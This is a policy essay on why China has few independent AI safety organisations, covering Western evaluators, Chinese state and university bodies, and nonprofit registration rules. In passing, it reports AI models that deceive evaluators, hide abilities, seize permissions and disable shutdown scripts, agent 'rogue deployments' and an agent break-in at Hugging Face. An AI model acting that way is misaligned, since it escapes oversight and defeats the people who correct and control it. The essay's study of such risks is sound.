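# Why China has few independent AI safety organisations, and what their absence leaves undone

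## What independent AI safety organisations do, and who does this work in China

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. The companies that build the systems do much of this work themselves, and since late 2023 several governments, starting with Britain and the United States, have set up institutes for it. Nonprofits independent of both test the companies' models, study how models fail, fund research and publicly criticise developers. China has very few such nonprofits, though its developers release some of the most capable models in the world. Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host who spent two weeks among Chinese researchers and companies in July 2026, concluded in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that the country has no equivalent of the American nonprofit sector and that its universities do this work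 instead.

An independent safety organisation works on AI risk, can publish unwelcome findings, and is not owned, directed or mainly funded by a developer or a government. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for the British government, so it is not independent in this sense, however candidly it reports.

### "Safety" and *anquan*

English-speaking researchers mostly use "AI safety" to refer to three problems. The first is misuse, such as using a model to break into a computer network or work out how to make a pathogen. The second is loss of control, where a model pursues a course that its operators did not intend and cannot readily stop or correct. The third is the reliability of safeguards, or whether the refusals, filters and monitoring around a model hold up when someone tries to get past them. These researchers worry most about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models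 at a given time. Use of the term varies even in English. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) point out in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that some national safety institutes concentrate on bias and privacy, while others put catastrophic risks first.

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, and officials also use it for a much wider range of things. The Chinese drafters of a national standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025, used "security" in its English title. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly used "safety" in its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), because its translators judged that the drafters were mainly discussing accidents, not sabotage.

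An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", starting with incitement to subvert state power, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The others cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The list does not include loss of control or help in making weapons. At least 90 per cent of a model's sampled output must be free of all 31 risks. The reference method for checking this requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others.

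In July 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave a stock answer about the government's care for ethnic cultures and named no programmes. Alibaba's model recommended some and also described the government's own work. A set of sample test questions that one of the standard's main drafting bodies had helped to write treats such preservation efforts as a threat to national unity, so an evasive answer is the safe one under the standard.

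Official usage of *anquan* increasingly includes the problems that worry researchers abroad. In September 2026 the national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, published a new edition of its guidance on AI risk. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, directed the work, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities, and rewrite or disable the scripts meant to shut them down. The same chapter also counts as *anquan* problems attackers who trick a model into producing illegal information, and foreign governments that use export controls to cut off the supply of chips. The previous edition also warned of a steep fall in demand for traditional labour, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed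 out.

Western observers disagree about how significant this is. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has argued that the official term now includes the risks that concern researchers elsewhere. Colville answers that political security still comes first. The 2026 framework, published more than a year after Colville wrote, strengthens Sheehan's case on vocabulary. But the framework is guidance, whereas the standard with the 31 risks supports filing, the government registration and review that a public generative AI service must pass before launch. Lee (2026), writing for an American think tank that focuses on competition with China, argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that a Chinese developer usually has more to fear from breaching the content rules than from a future capability threshold. She finds that the Chinese community working on frontier risks is small and has far less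 authority than the security and industrial ministries. A report from a major state-affiliated think tank, summarised in the newsletter AI Safety in China, offers some support for this. It acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

The ambiguity of *anquan* makes Chinese safety organisations harder to count. A company that advertises *anquan* testing may be checking whether a chatbot avoids forbidden political topics or whether it will help with a cyberattack, and the name of the service does not show which.

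### The kinds of independent body abroad

The most visible independent AI safety organisations are third-party evaluators, outside bodies that test a developer's model or check its safety claims. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies what AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can do and whether their developers could control them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, and to unpublished information about how the companies use them. Apollo Research, founded in London, specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who use or examine them.

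Research nonprofits develop safety methods as well as look for faults in models. Redwood Research works on ways to use a model safely even if its developer cannot trust it. FAR.AI's work includes measuring how easily an attacker can use prompts to bypass a model's safeguards. According to The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, finds OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the hardest to break, Google's and xAI's easier, and Chinese models easier still.

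The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI development and publishes an index that grades leading developers on their safety practices, which puts pressure on companies whether or not they cooperate.

A handful of philanthropic funders provide much of the money for this work. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. In October 2026 it gave $22.7 million to one research nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. Labenz describes the American pattern as a few unconventional people persuading one wealthy patron and then pursuing an unpopular idea for a decade. He credits this pattern with producing essentially the whole Western field, which somewhat understates the contribution of university groups that were working on the same problems early on.

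Shared workspaces are less well known. Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) provide offices where staff of different organisations, visiting researchers and newcomers work side by side. People find collaborators and jobs there, and sometimes start new organisations. When Tsinghua University in Beijing launched an AI safety hub in July 2026, speakers repeatedly said they hoped it would become like Constellation and LISA. They counted roughly sixteen such hubs worldwide.

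### Four tests of independence

Hardly any organisation is independent in every respect, so it helps to ask separately who appoints its leaders, who pays for it, who grants it access to the models it studies, and who can stop it from publishing.

Who appoints a leader matters because someone who owes the post to a ministry or a company has reason to avoid embarrassing it, even if nobody gives an order. The board of an American nonprofit typically chooses its own new members and hires the chief executive. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents in China are generally Communist Party officials, and that research priorities stay in line with national objectives. The Party could therefore replace a professor's superiors, though this does not establish what an individual professor may write.

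Money is easier to trace, at least where organisations disclose it. METR lists its donors, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does receive government money from the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR would no longer meet the definition of an independent organisation if a government or developer were its main funder. Its funding policy has a drawback. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder explained that judging developers' increasingly complex safety arguments takes people who could otherwise work for those developers, so METR has to compete with them for staff. Gifts in kind are harder to classify. MATS, an American nonprofit that trains safety researchers, reports in *Financial Transparency* that it received access to OpenAI products worth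 an estimated $120,000 in March 2026. It also publishes its bylaws and conflict-of-interest policy there.

Even METR depends on the companies it assesses to give it access. It uses a significant amount of free computing on their models, and it could not have examined their internal systems without their consent. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to take part in the next one. This dependence matters less when a developer releases a model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then download and run, as many leading Chinese developers do. Outsiders can test those models without the developer's permission, but they still cannot see unreleased models or how a company monitors its own service.

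A veto over publication may be a clause in a testing contract, a regulator's power to close the organisation down, or just the knowledge that a critical report would end a useful relationship. METR was able to publish critical findings in at least one case, when it reported that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. DeepSeek, by contrast, reportedly evaluates its own models for frontier risks internally and does not publish the results, according to Lee.

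### Who does safety work in China

Most of the Chinese bodies that work on frontier risks belong to a university, the state or a developer. The main ones are these:

- University groups: Tsinghua is the centre, with a policy institute (the Institute for AI International Governance) and the new safety hub in its College of AI.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory: a government-backed research institution that develops AI and also builds safety tests, including SALAD-Bench, which covers help with weapons and psychological manipulation, as Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, describe.
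- Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI): a government-backed developer of advanced AI whose main contribution to safety, in Elmgren and Guest's judgement, is bringing Chinese and foreign scientists together.
- China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT): a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that invites companies to register their models for assessment, then issues certificates and publicises the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.
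- China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA): a network of existing institutions, presented in 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, which mainly represents the country abroad and in June 2025 had no apparent staff or budget of its own, as Singer and colleagues found.
- Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance: a body that works much like a safety institute for the Beijing municipality, under Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
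- Company safety teams: ByteDance, for example, has reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, though most of the duties listed in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) concern the sourcing, cleaning and quality of training data.
- Concordia AI: a Beijing social enterprise, as SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025) puts it (a business that states a public purpose), which publishes research on Chinese AI safety and runs its own tests of frontier models.
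- Commercial vendors: firms such as RealAI and the internet security company Qihoo 360, which sell AI security products and services.

Concordia AI also publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, so much of what English-speaking readers know about this field comes from an organisation working in it.

Many of these bodies work together when the state writes its rules, so they are less separate than a list suggests. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. According to AI Safety in China, his vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for evaluating information security. The 41 organisations that drafted the generative AI standard include Tsinghua, Fudan and Peking universities, developers such as Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek,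 and both RealAI and Qihoo. Concordia AI is not among them, but the standard mostly concerns content, so its absence may not be surprising.

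## Explanations of why China has so few

People who study Chinese AI explain the shortage in four main ways. Some blame political control, and others a lack of money and jobs. A third group thinks that little is missing, because the state and the universities already do the work. A fourth explanation is that the American and British sector is unusual and China resembles most other countries. Many writers combine these explanations, and Labenz's report of his trip includes elements of all four.

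### Political control

*The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), by the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang, begins by comparing how the United States and China make AI policy. In the United States, courts, companies, researchers, journalists, campaign groups and local communities try to influence it, often in opposition to one another. In China the state decides. Experts can advise it within permitted limits and people can complain online, but neither can put independent pressure on the government.

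Wang attributes the scarcity of these organisations to the government, which crushed independent nongovernmental organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour and free-speech activists after Xi Jinping came to power in 2012. In other countries, such groups and people turn private worries into lawsuits, campaigns or news stories. American parents who believe that a chatbot contributed to their child's suicide have sued the company behind it. Chinese parents could complain online about a similar product, but they would have no network of advocacy groups, investigative journalists and public-interest lawyers able to challenge the company and the state openly.

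Her clearest example is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University. Lao criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019, and more recently warned that a proposed national online identity system would greatly expand state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Lao's position at a leading university, the same one that houses the new AI safety hub, did not protect her when she criticised the state's own use of technology.

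Surveys suggest that the Chinese public is less receptive to critics of AI. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Wang is cautious about this result. Censors have removed articles that asked whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world, and others that warned that creative work would get worse. The survey therefore cannot show what people would think after an open debate.

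Wang objects that the state picks both the problem and the remedy, though she accepts that it tolerates some criticism and acts on some of it. People can discuss job losses and scams, especially if they present their concerns as a matter of responsible governance. A Chinese court recently ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss an employee on the grounds that AI had taken his job. Regulators also move quickly against products they consider harmful, such as chatbots designed to make users emotionally dependent.

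This explains the lack of campaigners better than the lack of technical researchers. Wang's cases mostly concern surveillance, labour and political speech, and she does not name an AI safety organisation that the authorities closed or refused to register. Chinese readers can follow the debate about catastrophic risk fairly easily. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a long essay on the dangers of advanced AI in January 2026, an influential Chinese account on the messaging platform WeChat posted a faithful summary a day later, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). In November the Party's own theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

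Even when a subject is permitted, an organisation's position on it matters. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slower development, and Lee notes that when Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". A Chinese group that campaigned for a slowdown would be opposing the government's stated position, whereas one that tested models for dangerous abilities would not, unless it published findings that embarrassed a ministry or a favoured company.

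### Money and careers

Nick Corvino gives more weight to the lack of money. In a 5 October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, he described independent safety researchers in China as having "basically no money", according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). He argued that philanthropy and full-time posts are scarce, and that both the funding and the rules for nonprofits favour work inside established institutions.

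One explanation is that independent organisations struggle to recruit, so they would be scarce even if nobody forbade them. A graduate in Beijing who wants to work on AI safety can join a university, a state-backed laboratory or a developer, all of which offer a salary and some prospect of promotion. An independent group may be able to offer neither. It also has to compete with developers for staff, which is difficult even for METR, with its American donors. Because few such groups exist, few people get the experience of running one and are ready to start another.

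*AI Safety in China*, an older LessWrong post unconnected with the newsletter of that name, gives a rough estimate that 10 to 20 people in the whole country had jobs in AI safety at the time, most of them expatriates. The post doesn't explain how it reached that figure. Chinese safety research has grown a great deal since then, but most of the growth has been in universities.

Corvino also traces the expansion of China's modern charity sector to the period after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, with the Charity Law of 2016 as a milestone. This history may help explain what Labenz heard in 2026, that most Chinese nonprofits provide services for some obvious social problem and that donors prefer causes everyone can agree on. Donors can easily see what disaster relief achieves. It is harder to explain research into whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, and such research may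 lead nowhere.

Selling services could in principle replace donations, but customers mostly want help with regulatory filings. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes small vendors that offer to prepare a company's application for roughly $2,000 to $11,000. Larger firms such as RealAI also study loss of control, though RealAI would not say how many customers it had. According to the newsletter, companies have little reason to pay for deeper tests because regulators have concentrated on political and social content. In the West, foundations pay for much of that work, so it does not have to make a profit.

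As EconoTimes points out, the available donation figures do not show how much money reaches the independent groups, so "basically no money" is the impression of a well-placed observer. A recent counterexample is Tsinghua's safety hub, whose organisers said at its launch that its money came from neither the government nor the university. Labenz guessed that it was philanthropic. If he is right, a donor in or outside China is now willing to pay for AI safety work in Beijing. But the money went to a group inside a university, as Corvino's argument would lead one to expect.

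### A different division of labour

Many observers argue that a country can lack safety nonprofits without neglecting safety. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr 2026) uses this argument to criticise Amodei's plan for slowing AI development. The plan starts with independent evaluators inside AI companies, moves on to regulation and coordination among democracies, and seeks agreements with China only at the end. Carr replies that China already has an extensive system of rules, assessments, filing, technical standards and government oversight, built in stages as the technology developed.

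Under this system, the Cyberspace Administration of China can stop a product from launching, which no nonprofit can do. METR can publish a worrying report, but it relies on a developer or a politician to act on it. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the agency held back Chinese chatbots for about six months in 2023 while officials wrote standards. Companies now deal with the agency every week and sometimes every day, and their services go through a provincial review and then a national one. While Labenz was in the country, new rules came in that banned AI companions for minors.

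People in China also seem to think this arrangement is proper. Labenz asked why Chinese companies that had signed international safety commitments in Seoul never published the frameworks they had promised. His best guess was that both companies and officials see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own would be overstepping. ChinaTalk similarly finds that people in China assume the state is responsible for both safety and the direction of the market. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi presented safety as a problem for governments, calling on countries to build legal, monitoring, early-warning and emergency-response systems and to "keep AI under human control".

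Another part of the explanation is confidence in the state's ability to act in an emergency. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. Someone who believes this would work has less reason to want small organisations looking for early signs of trouble.

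Chinese universities do the AI safety research. Labenz thinks that Chinese academics took up the subject faster than American academics did, but more slowly than American nonprofits did. At the Tsinghua launch, researchers presented work that built on studies by METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and showed those organisations' logos on their slides.

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, defends part of this account. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), he and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng discussed the country's AI safety field, which their host considered much more advanced than outsiders generally appreciate. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an October 2025 interview, Tse discussed China's requirement that companies test models before deployment. But he started an organisation outside both the state and the universities, so he presumably thinks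 they leave some work for others to do.

The division of labour looks weaker for two risks: loss of control over AI, and AI helping people make weapons. The generative AI standard leaves both out, and TC260's framework covers them only as guidance. ChinaTalk reports that officials have responded little to leading Chinese companies' poor results on tests for such risks.

Chinese regulation also applies mainly to services offered to the public, not to the release of model weights. Labenz gathered that officials and researchers are comfortable with open releases partly because the government could largely reverse one within China. It could press cloud providers to drop a model, and perhaps find unregistered operators through their electricity use. No other government has that much control, so the release would be permanent everywhere else. Foreign users therefore have an interest in independent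 testing of Chinese models, even if everyone in China is satisfied with the regulator.

Professors may also avoid some subjects. The professors Labenz met had built conventional careers and tried not to seem strange. One of them, who had published widely on safety, said that he and his colleagues did not really read *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario about a race to superhuman AI, because it was "too political". One conversation is weak evidence, but it suggests that moving safety work into universities changes which questions people ask.

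### The Western sector as the exception

The lack of independent organisations in China may have more to do with the United States and Britain than with China itself, where the other explanations look for causes. The American field, which in Labenz's account began with a few patrons, still depends heavily on a small number of donors. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The next wave of such money depends on AI companies listing their shares. Some donor money also goes well beyond research. A Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the safety movement is putting $10 million into journalism about AI, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026).

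Besides having rich donors, the field drew many of its early members from the intellectual community around LessWrong and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Neither has easily attracted people in China. The LessWrong author who estimated the number of safety jobs called effective altruism "a toxic brand" there and advised safety advocates to dissociate themselves from it. That is one person's opinion, though it fits Labenz's impression that Chinese researchers share the American community's technical interests but not its culture. He was also told that some people in China regard AI safety as a Western operation to slow the country down, although he met nobody who said they believed it.

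Most countries have not produced a sector like the American one. *dorms for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists London, San Francisco and perhaps Singapore as the places with significant impact. The writer, who lives between London and Beijing, thinks that China could have a similar impact and that the field in general has enough talent but lacks routes into the work.

Japan, South Korea, India and France all have government-backed AI safety institutes, but their independent sectors are small. Japan has the AI Alignment Network, a nonprofit that promotes research on making AI systems follow human intentions. France has more, including SaferAI, which rates how well developers manage risk, and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, which does research and public education. The French groups show that independent safety organisations can form outside English-speaking countries,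 but none of the four countries has anything close to the cluster of organisations in Berkeley and London.

Japan and South Korea are particularly useful comparisons because neither restricts political activity as China does. If they also have few independent safety organisations, political control cannot fully explain why a country has so few. It could still explain much of the shortage in China, which has far more AI researchers and several of the world's leading developers. One would expect China to have more evaluators than Japan, because it has more models to test and more people able to test them.

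Labenz does not think rich donors are enough. He stresses that Americans can start a nonprofit around an eccentric idea without government permission, and he doubts the field would exist if they had needed it. His history of the American sector therefore also supports Wang's explanation.

### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Political control and lack of money can both be part of the explanation, and the first can contribute to the second. A wealthy Chinese donor may avoid AI safety because it seems obscure, or because a grant to an outspoken group could cause trouble with the authorities. The reason cannot be inferred from the group's lack of money alone. The history of the Western field is compatible with both explanations, since it explains why the sector arose in America and Britain, while Chinese politics and funding may explain why it did not spread to China.

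The sharpest disagreement is between Wang and those who see a legitimate division of labour. Little public debate and a dominant state would fit both views. Labenz thinks that companies and officials accept the arrangement, whereas Wang warns against treating silence under censorship as consent. They may be talking about different people. Company executives and professors might sincerely prefer to leave standards to the government, while workers or parents who disagree have no organisation to speak for them.

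The explanations imply different outcomes if a Chinese billionaire offered to fund an independent evaluator for ten years. If money is the main obstacle, good researchers would take the jobs and the evaluator would soon publish results. If Wang is right, it would struggle to get approval, or would survive by avoiding criticism of the state. If people are content with the present division of labour, the founders might ask why the money should not go to Tsinghua instead. And if the Western sector grew out of an unusual community, the evaluator might have money and permission but too few people who wanted to spend a career on the problem.

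Nobody has run quite this experiment, so the disagreement comes down to five factual questions:

- **Do the rules block registration?** A Chinese nonprofit generally needs a state or Party-approved sponsor. If no suitable body will sponsor a group working on AI risk, extra money will not create one. If groups can register without much trouble, or operate as companies, the legal part of the political explanation loses force.
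- **Is foreign money barred?** American donors could make up for a shortage of Chinese ones, but foreign nonprofits must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner. It matters whether this stops grants for AI safety or only makes them slow and risky.
- **What may a group say?** Publishing a comparison of models is different from accusing a named company of recklessness or criticising a regulator. Wang's explanation is strongest if groups can do the first but not the others.
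- **Is there domestic money?** China has many rich people and large public research budgets. Corvino's explanation depends on how much of this money could go to independent safety work, and on whether donors stay away from lack of interest or from fear.
- **Do the substitutes work?** Universities, state institutes and commercial testers would have to examine the most dangerous abilities of Chinese models and publish bad results about powerful companies. If they do, China has lost little by having so few independent organisations. If they do not, the division of labour describes how China organises the work but does not show that anyone is doing all of it.

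## Whether registration rules keep out domestic nonprofits

China has no special registration procedure for AI safety groups. A group that wanted to register as a nonprofit would apply under the same rules as an old people's home or a trade association. Those rules normally let either of two offices reject an applicant.

### The three legal forms

A Chinese nonprofit can be an association, a foundation or a social service organisation. An association is a body of members with a common aim. A foundation is a nonprofit legal person that uses donated property for public welfare (Zhu Shaoming, *Non-Governmental Organizations in China*, 2013). A social service organisation has no members. Under the State Council's *Provisional Regulations on the Registration and Management of Civil, Non-Enterprise Institutions* (1998), companies, other organisations or private citizens can set one up with non-state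 money to provide a nonprofit service. Private schools, private clinics and some research institutes use this form.

The State Council's regulation on associations, *社会团体登记管理条例* (1998, amended 2016), requires at least 50 individual members or 30 member institutions, so ten people could not form an association. An association also needs fixed premises, full-time staff and funds of 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for a national body or 30,000 yuan for a local one.

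The premier signed a further revision on 17 March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier signs decree to revise regulations on registration administration* (2026). Lexis China's *State Council to Revise Administrative Regulations on the Registration of Social Organizations* (2026) summarises it as mainly concerning mergers, closures and unpaid debts. Official guidelines issued that June for international science bodies still use the figures of 50 and 30, so the membership threshold has probably not changed.

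### How dual management works

The founders must first find a supervisory unit, which has to be a government department or a government-authorised organisation working in the same field and at the same level of government. For a group testing AI models in Beijing, the city's science and technology commission would be the obvious choice. The founders can apply to the civil affairs department only once they have the supervisory unit's written approval. Until they are registered, they may only prepare. *关于改革社会组织管理制度促进社会组织健康有序发展的意见* (2016), a joint policy document from the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, also bars them from announcing their plans or appealing to the general public for money.

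In July 2025, the Shanghai district of Fengxian published its rules for scientific social service organisations, which give an idea of the paperwork. The district science and technology commission's *奉贤区科技类民办非企业单位登记审查与管理暂行办法* (2025) requires founders to explain why their organisation is necessary, cite national policy on its subject, and show that they have some authority and influence in the field. They must also submit the research team's CVs, a list of equipment, a lease, a pledge on Party-building, and a promise from the funders that their starting capital is a gift. The commission then has 20 working days to decide.

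The civil affairs department makes the second decision. It has 60 days to rule on an association and must give reasons if it refuses. It can refuse if the association's aims would harm national unity, state security, the public interest or "social morality", if the founders lied, or if any founder has ever had a criminal sentence that removed their political rights. It can also refuse if a similar association already exists in the area and officials see no need for another. Fengxian applies the same test to scientific organisations. This would matter a great deal for AI safety, because it is useful to have several evaluators check the same models. For example, a Chinese registrar could decide that there was no need for both METR and Apollo Research, because they overlap considerably.

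The supervisory unit has more freedom to refuse than the civil affairs department. The association regulation sets no deadline for its answer and does not require it to give reasons. The unit also has little incentive to agree. It is not allowed to charge for its work, and Song Yongjun's briefing *2025年社会组织管理重要政策解读*, prepared for nonprofits in Sichuan, lists nine duties for it. The 2016 policy makes it responsible for the group's political education, finances, staffing, seminars, foreign contacts and donations from abroad. Officials who neglect their duties can face disciplinary action. If a group published an embarrassing finding about a leading Chinese developer, the officials who had sponsored it would probably have to explain themselves. They would get little credit if the group did good work quietly. This is an inference from the rules, but it suggests why a department might refuse a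 group it had nothing against.

Supervision continues after registration. New inspection rules for associations, the Ministry of Civil Affairs' *社会团体年度检查办法* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. Each year an association reports on its activities, staff changes, spending, funding sources and Party work. If it has a supervisory unit, that unit reviews the report first. An association that refuses inspection, or works outside the purposes in its charter, can receive a warning or a suspension, and in serious cases lose its registration. A group registered to study software reliability would therefore risk these penalties if it began to campaign against a developer.

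Operating as an association without registering is illegal. The civil affairs department can ban the group and confiscate its illegal assets, and the police can punish the people involved even if they have committed no crime. Zhu Gaoxiang (2026) reports in *上半年各级民政部门累计处置非法社会组织702个* that officials dealt with 702 unregistered organisations in the first half of 2026. They banned 63, ordered 399 to dissolve and helped 77 to register. The main targets were bodies that pretended to have official backing or put "China" in their names without permission. New technology industries are not exempt, since the organisations banned in 2025 included a "China Low-Altitude Economy Alliance", according to Li Yumei (2026) in *打击冒用“全国”等字样命名 去年共取缔各类非法社会组织203个*. A few researchers who meet to discuss papers resemble these targets less than a group that gives itself a grand name and issues certificates.

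### The Party's place inside a nonprofit

Article 2 of Beijing's model charter for associations, *北京市社会团体章程示范文本*, commits an association to the Party's overall leadership and to setting up a Party organisation. The 2016 policy calls for a Party branch in every nonprofit that can support one, and a visiting instructor or liaison officer in the rest. The branch gives its opinion on important decisions, large expenses, large donations and foreign activities. If nobody in the organisation is suited to be branch secretary, a higher Party body can send someone.

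A 2023 amendment to the Charity Law, in force since September 2024, added a similar principle to Article 4, that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party, according to EconoTimes. The new sentence did not create another approval stage, and Party-building had already been official policy for years. A research nonprofit that did not seek charitable status would still find much the same commitment in its model charter.

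It is hard to judge from the texts how much a Party branch would limit an AI safety group. On paper, the branch comments but does not decide, and if its members were three of the group's own engineers, it might change very little. Universities and many private companies also have Party branches, so a group could not avoid them just by choosing another legal form. But a nonprofit under dual management also has a government office that vets its proposed leaders and supervises its seminars, so it would struggle to prove its independence from the government even if no official ever asked it to change a report.

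### Registering without a supervisory unit

In March 2013 the government announced that four kinds of nonprofit could skip the supervisory unit and apply directly to the civil affairs department: trade associations, science and technology bodies, charities, and organisations serving local communities. An AI safety group could reasonably have claimed to be a science and technology body.

The 2016 policy kept the four categories but defined some of them more tightly. Science and technology groups could now register directly only if they engaged in academic research and exchange in the natural sciences and engineering. Groups outside the four categories stayed under dual management. Officials who receive a direct application must seek opinions widely, and can consult other departments or outside experts. A ministry that disliked a group could therefore still object, though it would no longer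 have a formal veto.

Progress since then has been slow and uneven. *关于推动行业协会商会深化改革的意见* (2026), a policy on trade associations from the two general offices, still lists drafting direct-registration rules for them as a future task. In June 2026 three national bodies issued guidelines for international organisations in the natural sciences and engineering, which require a national-level supervisory unit and at least 2 million yuan in donated funds (Ren Huan, 2026, *三部门发文规范国际科技组织成立登记*). Fengxian defines its scientific organisations in the same words that the 2016 policy uses for direct registration, but still asks them to get the science commission's approval unless separate Shanghai rules provide otherwise.

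Other cities have been less strict. The Guangzhou government's *广州市社会组织管理办法* (2014) provides for a supervisory unit only where national law requires prior approval, as it does for private schools and clinics. Beijing evidently has some associations without a supervisory unit, because the notes to its model charter list the clauses that such associations can delete. Groups that register directly still face outside oversight. In Shanghai, the government department for the relevant industry gives its opinion on them at the annual inspection, according to the Shanghai Civil Affairs Bureau's *关于开展本市社会团体、社会服务机构、基金会2025年度检查和年度报告的公告* (2025).

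Whether an AI safety group could use this route depends on how it described its work. Research into why a model's safeguards fail is plainly engineering, but a study of how the government should regulate developers would probably put the group back under dual management. Grading named companies in public, as the Future of Life Institute does, would be hard to describe as "academic research and exchange". The founders could improve their chances by writing a narrow technical charter, but they would then have to keep to it.

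### Ten researchers in Beijing

Suppose ten researchers in Beijing want to test frontier models for dangerous abilities and publish the results. They have some savings and a Chinese donor who is interested but wants a receipt. They are too few to form an association, which leaves two nonprofit forms and two alternatives.

| | Who approves it | What it may receive | How it is taxed | Who can close it |
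|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social service organisation | A supervisory unit, then the civil affairs department; only the latter if direct registration is open to it | Donations, grants and fees for services, but founders cannot take profits | Donations are exempt if the tax authorities recognise it as a nonprofit; fees are generally taxable | The civil affairs department; in some places the loss of its supervisory unit also forces it to close |
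| Foundation | Usually the same two bodies | Donations and income from its investments | As above; donors can also deduct gifts if it has the right status | The civil affairs department |
| University centre | The university | Research grants, gifts and contracts, all through the university | The university deals with the tax | The university |
| Company | The market regulator | Investment, loans, customers' fees and private gifts | Profits at a standard rate of 25 per cent, less for many small firms; gifts count as income | Its owners; the market regulator can revoke its licence |

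The social service organisation suits their plans best on paper. Fengxian's rules list testing and the evaluation of technology among its permitted activities and set no minimum sum of money. If Beijing's officials took the same view, the researchers might have enough savings, but they would be giving the money away for good. Guidelines issued in October 2026 confirm that when a public-benefit nonprofit closes, its remaining assets must go to a similar purpose, not to its founders, according to CCTV News's *中国进一步健全社会组织退出机制* (2026). In Fengxian, an organisation whose supervisory unit withdraws must also find a new one within 90 days or dissolve, and the unit does not have to prove any wrongdoing to withdraw.

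Salaries would also be a problem. To keep its tax exemption, a nonprofit may pay its staff, on average, no more than twice the local average for similar organisations. That limit is low compared with what an AI developer pays.

A foundation makes more sense for the donor than for the researchers. The 2004 regulation on foundations requires at least 2 million yuan (about $290,000) in starting capital, and foundations are designed to hold and spend donated money, not to run a laboratory. Since January 2026, charities have also had to publish the names of their founders and main donors on a national website, under the Ministry of Civil Affairs' *慈善组织信息公开办法* (2025), so a donor nervous about being associated with AI safety might prefer a less public arrangement.

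The university centre is the easiest option if one of the ten is already a professor. It needs no registration of its own, and it gives them access to students, computing and public research grants. The donor can give through the university and get a receipt. But they would not control the centre's bank account or sign its contracts, and the university could merge it into another department or decline to renew it. They would also be only as independent of the developers they tested as the university was, and many Chinese universities have research partnerships with technology companies.

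A company would be the quickest to set up. China registered an average of 26,000 new enterprises a day in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China reports daily average of 26,000 new businesses in 2025* (2026). The ten could choose their own director, and they would not need a supervisory unit or a review of whether Beijing already had enough AI testers. But the gift would be taxable income for the company, and the donor could not claim a tax deduction for it.

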